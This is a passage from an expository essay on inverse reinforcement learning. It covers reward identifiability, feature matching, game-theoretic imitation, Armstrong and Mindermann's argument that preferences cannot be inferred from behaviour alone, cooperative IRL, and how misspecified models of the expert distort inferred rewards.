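The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Setting v to zero leaves f = λ log π(a|s), the reward of an expert who gives no weight to the future. A driver who chooses the right lane 90% of the time has the same policy whether they are planning for an exit two miles ahead or just like the right lane.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended this result to continuous states and actions. They added that rewards can also change freely in situations that the expert encounters with probability zero. An expert of this kind takes every action some of the time, so no such expert could reach those situations.

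Their result also shows that the weights on a short list of features are unique if no weighted sum of the features, apart from the all-zero one, amounts to potential shaping in the situations the expert can reach. Shaping cannot make one route to the same destination better than another, so the number of turns meets this condition, and −0.83 is the only weight that fits the second driver. Abbeel and Ng's five lane features do not meet it, because raising all five weights equally is a form of shaping.

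All this assumes that the expert's randomness has the right form and that λ is known. Kang proves that the standard economic model, in which people always choose what is best for them but have random tastes that the observer cannot see, produces exactly the same behaviour, so the observer cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct. Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, an assumption Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). This supplies one number per state, as many as v leaves open, but the economist chooses these numbers rather than estimating them from the data.

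### When a second environment helps

A second set of observations can replace such assumptions. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the experts share the same f(s, a) and their environments or discount factors differ enough. The test is whether two functions w and w̃ can satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. If this forces at least one of them to be constant, the reward has nowhere left to vary.

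The two-lane road passes the test when the second environment is the same road on ice, where half the attempts to change lane fail. Staying in a lane works the same way in both environments, so the equation for staying gives w = w̃. The equation for changing from A to B then becomes w(B) = ½w(A) + ½w(B), so w(A) = w(B), and w is constant. The road also passes when the second environment has a different discount factor. If the driver can pick either lane at each step, comparing the two starting lanes shows that w and w̃ differ between lanes by the same amount d, and comparing the two actions gives γd = γ̃d. Since γ and γ̃ are different, d must be zero, so w is again constant.

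The environments should not be too similar. If the second road is only slightly damp, the equations barely differ, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. The result also requires each action to have the same reward in both environments, which fails if the driver's reward depends on the lane the car reaches.

Recent work studies which environments to observe. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. One layout leaves strictly more rewards possible, so a reward learned only there can fail in the other, while a reward learned in the more informative layout works in both. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. Their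 method first cycles through all the available environments, then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations in their experiments, and its guarantee covers environments with any transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that rewards can transfer without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

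### Playing against the worst reward

A matching learner is only as good as its expert, even with maximum entropy or a better-identified reward. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner does almost as well as the expert, but "also almost as badly". They proposed a method that can do better than the expert if the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad.

They scaled the features so that more is never worse. Their collision feature, for example, is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise. The true weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scaled them to add up to one. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights, with the value

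v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest, so the learner maximises its smallest lead.

Suppose the features are speed and safety, and the expert averages 0.5 and 0.4 per step. One available policy scores 0.9 and 0.5, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, so they beat the expert by (0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0.5). Choosing the first policy with probability 5/8 and the second otherwise beats the expert by 0.25 on both features. The learner therefore gains 0.25 per step over the expert under every permitted choice of weights, while a policy that matched the expert's feature averages would gain nothing.

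The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and for any fixed weights an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert.

To find ψ, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight from features on which that policy has a large lead over the expert to the others, and repeats. It returns an even mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, instead of k ln k as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For 15 features and the tolerance used earlier, the explicit bounds for the two algorithms are about the same. For 1,000 features, they are about 1.15 million rounds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 28,000 for Syed and Schapire's.

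Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
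| Game method, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so the bad expert's demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. The improvement came from the signs. The fast expert did influence the learner, which had to match the expert's speed in case only speed mattered. The learner still hit a car every two seconds. No policy can exceed the top speed, so v* was zero here and the theorem did not guarantee any improvement, including the drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions per second.

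Whether the learner improved on the bad expert depends on what that expert wanted. A driver who goes out of the way to hit cars gives some evidence of liking collisions, and if the driver does like them, the learner did terribly by the driver's standards. The method rules out in advance the possibility that an expert likes collisions.

If the designer does not know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Exceeding the expert on one then means falling short by the same amount on the other, so the learner can avoid falling short only by matching the expert exactly on that feature. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and turns the method back into imitation. A designer can also do it for only some features, for instance to match the expert's choice of lane while reducing collisions as far as possible.

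### Learned discriminators and correct answers

The game also works without a fixed list of features. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the opponent is a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) treats this method, maximum entropy IRL and Syed and Schapire's algorithm as different ways of solving one game between a policy and a reward. This version of the game allows the negative of every reward, so the solution is to imitate the expert, as it is when the signs are unknown.

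Swamy and colleagues proved that when a method solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, the number of interactions it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. They also proved that starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations avoids this growth. However, small errors may then compound over a long task.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a setting where the learner doesn't need to match the expert. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model on questions with good answers. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and the model needs to produce only one. Joshi and colleagues assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known finite set, and assume nothing about how the demonstrator picks among correct answers.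 They prove that the usual training method, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, can fail under this assumption. Their method resembles Syed and Schapire's. If the demonstrator is always correct, the number of examples their method needs grows with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Syed and Schapire's analysis.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, adapt the technique to a learner that must produce new valid sentences of an unknown language after seeing examples. In the simplest case, the learner starts by giving each candidate language equal weight. It scores each unseen sentence by the total weight of the languages that contain it, and outputs the sentence with the highest score. When the next true example arrives, the learner discards every language that excludes it, and doubles the weight of every remaining language that excludes the learner's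 sentence. The learner's sentence scored at least as high as the true example, so the doubling never adds more weight than the discarding removes, and the total never grows. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true language, so with 1,000 candidates the learner can make at most nine mistakes, even if it never works out which language is true.

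## What matching does and does not answer about learning human values

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee seems to avoid a well-known argument that nobody can infer human values from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) pointed out that behaviour depends on two unknowns, the person's reward and the "planner", which is the function that turns this reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A driver who misses an exit may have wanted to miss it, or may have been distracted.

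### Any reward fits any behaviour

A planner p turns a reward R into a policy, and the pair (p, R) fits a person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows both the environment and the policy perfectly, so further observation could add nothing. They prove that every reward still fits every policy, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

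Suppose a driver wants to get home quickly but misses her exit whenever she is on the phone. That is how most people would explain her behaviour, but three much stranger pairs fit it equally well:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- **Greedy planner.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the driver actually does and 0 for anything else. She misses the exit because she wants to.
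- **Anti-greedy planner, reward reversed.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else. She does the worst possible thing at every moment.

Watching her in other environments need not settle the matter, because she could be distracted or perverse in all of them.

This ambiguity can make a machine that tries to act on her reward perform badly. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The argument uses the reward R whose best and worst policies differ most in value. That difference, G, is the largest regret possible. Under R, the machine's regret is the best value minus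 its own. Under −R, the best and worst policies swap places, so its regret is its own value under R minus the worst value under R. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data gives little reason to reject the three strange pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program that describes a planner and a reward needs only one more short step, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three strange pairs are close to this limit because a few extra commands turn the policy into any of them.

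A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that a sensible explanation needs more information is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code.

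However, one problem remains even if the conjecture is false. For any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, we can reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the driver wants to get home or to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

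### What a matching learner inherits

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". They did not need to separate the reward from the planner, because feature expectations depend only on the expert's behaviour. The learner aims for the same feature expectations whichever reward and planner produced that behaviour.

But the guarantee compares the learner with the expert and not with the best possible policy. If V* is the best achievable value, the learner's regret is

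V* − V(learner) = [V* − V(expert)] + [V(expert) − V(learner)].

The first bracket is the expert's regret and the second is at most ε, so the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus ε. It also can't be much smaller than the expert's regret.

Suppose the driver takes her exit on 80% of trips, and the only feature is whether she takes it. If its weight is 1, the best policy is worth 1 and hers is worth 0.8, so her regret is 0.2. If the weight is −1, the best policy is worth 0 and hers is worth −0.8, so her regret is 0.8. A learner that matches her has the same regrets. They add up to 1, the full range of values, so the larger one must be at least half of that range, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue.

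The two results are compatible because a policy can be close to the expert under every reward in Abbeel and Ng's class even though no policy is close to the best under every reward. Syed and Schapire could improve on the expert because they assumed which features are good, a normative assumption that rules out the reversed reward.

### Different abilities bring the reward back

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished imitation, which can at best equal human performance, from ambitious value learning. The latter seeks a utility function, a numerical measure of what humans care about, that a more capable system could optimise to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah argued that even with unlimited computing power and data, including observations of people in simulated worlds with false memories, the system would need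 a good model of human mistakes to know what to improve.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that the system could start from how people want their lives to go. Shah replied that this assumes people are reliable on that one subject, and the commenter admitted they were almost certainly wrong about it. Shah thought ambitious value learning was probably the wrong goal.

The reward also matters when the expert makes no mistakes but the learner has different options. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Abbeel co-wrote, gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1.

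The robot cannot match the human's totals. If it picks the closest single option, it makes 50 of each item whatever the human does. For example, a human who makes two paperclips has totals of (2, 0), which are about 69 away from (50, 50) and 88 away from (90, 0). If only paperclips matter to this human, the robot makes 50 of them when it could have made 90. The closest mixture of options is worse still, averaging 46 paperclips and 44 staples.

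Matching proportions would solve this case but fail in others. If θ = 0.52, the human makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1. A robot that copies the proportions makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would be worth 50.

The robot therefore has to estimate θ. Its three options are worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50, so making 50 of each is best only if θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the robot has nothing more to learn, it should act on its average estimate of θ. Suppose the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely, and the human simply makes the most valuable items. When the human makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that θ is above 1/2. Its average estimate is then 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips.

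This gives the human a reason to behave differently. With θ = 0.49, the most valuable choice is two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the human is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each is better when the combined value of 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 1/2.

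Expert behaviour is therefore not generally the best way to teach a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a navigation task with 500 random rewards, using a robot that ran maximum entropy IRL. The robot performed significantly better after the instructive demonstrations. In one case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive demonstration visited both good areas. A robot that only matched the feature totals of the instructive demonstration would keep splitting its time between the two areas, so matching works best when the demonstrator is doing the task rather than teaching it.

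### New environments and missing features

A match in one environment may give no guidance in another. Suppose a driver can choose any of three lanes and always takes the right lane, until roadworks close it. Her feature totals for the right, middle and left lanes, scaled to add up to one, were (1, 0, 0). Always taking the middle lane gives (0, 1, 0), and always taking the left gives (0, 0, 1). Both are equally far from her totals, so matching gives no reason to choose one over the other, even if she strongly prefers one.

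An inferred reward would give an answer, but possibly a bad one, as on the icy two-lane road. Joar Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that even a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the disagreement between rewards almost complete. Skalse illustrates this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. Rewards of 1 for all three outcomes average 1, and so do rewards of −1, 3 and 1 respectively. Without the slipperiness, the agent always moves straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. This example can't arise with Abbeel and Ng's rewards, which depend only on the current state, but the closed-lane problem still can.

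Economists often infer preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so there was little direct evidence from past purchases of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues used a model to estimate car owners' preferences and simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A learner that matched purchases under the old tax could not have made this prediction, although the prediction depends on assuming that car owners choose rationally.

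Missing features limit matching even in a familiar environment. If a designer records lanes and collisions but not how safe cyclists feel, the learned reward cannot include cyclists' sense of safety, whatever the demonstrations show.

The features can also leave out what the expert believes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, a commuter may avoid a bridge because she thinks it is closed. A reward inferred from her routes would include a dislike of the bridge. Matching does not require attributing that dislike to her, but a learner that matched her routes would keep avoiding the bridge after she learned that it was open.

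Near-expert performance on a familiar task may be all anyone wants. Abbeel and Ng wanted a car that drives about as well as a competent person, and we can judge whether it does without first settling what drivers ultimately value. Staying close to the expert is also safer than optimising a reward that might be wrong. I see no flaw in this argument for ordinary driving, but it is much weaker for a system meant to do things no human can do, because there is no expert to match.

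### When the model of the expert is wrong

Methods that infer a reward need some model of the planner, and simple models of human behaviour are always partly wrong. Skalse's thesis shows that some errors do little harm. A model in which better actions are more likely still identifies the best policies, provided the expert takes the best actions most often. But small errors in the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the observed action frequencies can make the inferred reward badly wrong. These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, and prior knowledge about the reward may reduce the risk.

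Suppose a driver chooses the right lane 50.1% of the time, but an observer records 49.9%. Under the usual model of noisy choice, the observer infers a slight preference for the left lane, and a system that optimises the inferred reward always drives on the left. A matching learner's share of time in each lane would differ from the driver's by only 0.2 percentage points.

An error in the discount factor has a similar effect, because potential shaping cancels out for only one value of γ. With γ = 0.9, adding 900 to the reward for entering a side road and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later makes no difference, because the 1,000 is discounted to 900. With γ = 0.91, it is discounted to 910, and the net change of −10 could outweigh the driver's other reasons for taking the side road.

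Matching also uses a discount factor, but a small error in it does limited harm. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes any policy's value by at most 1/0.09 − 1/0.1, or about 1.1. The learner can therefore fall short of the expert by at most about 2.2 plus ε, where values range from about −11 to 11. Matching thus does not need a model of the planner, though it still needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment.

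Matching is harder when demonstrators are imperfect. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by copying the viewer's previous choice, but no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. A matching learner inherits the viewer's early mistakes, but these matter less as the record grows. For example, if total regret after T choices is at most √T, the average after 10,000 choices is at most 0.01.

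Some demonstrators never improve, but each may know something that the others do not. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within a stated distance of optimal. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, and measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

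A learner that matched the 20 demonstrators' average would be limited by their ignorance, since it would do no better than picking one of them at random for each trip. Kim and colleagues' method can do better because someone states in advance how far each demonstrator is from optimal. That is an assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it cannot come from behaviour alone.

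Reward learning can also confuse means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method infers rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events, assuming that people consider only the rewards within each sequence. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the method can credit a useful step with the value of what it leads to.

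Marklund and colleagues show how damaging this can be in an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount. The agent can stay on the stepping stone, but after reaching the goal it must spend a long time in the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each stay in the common state lasts 100 steps on average. Repeatedly going for the goal then earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the stepping stone 5 points, then under that reward staying there earns 5 per step, while going for the goal earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and actually earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

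A learner that matched the time a competent person spent in each state would avoid this trap, because it would visit the goal as often as the person did. But it would also copy the person's way of reaching the goal. An assistant that matched Alice's meals would keep serving her vegetables, even if she disliked them and a healthy ice cream became available.
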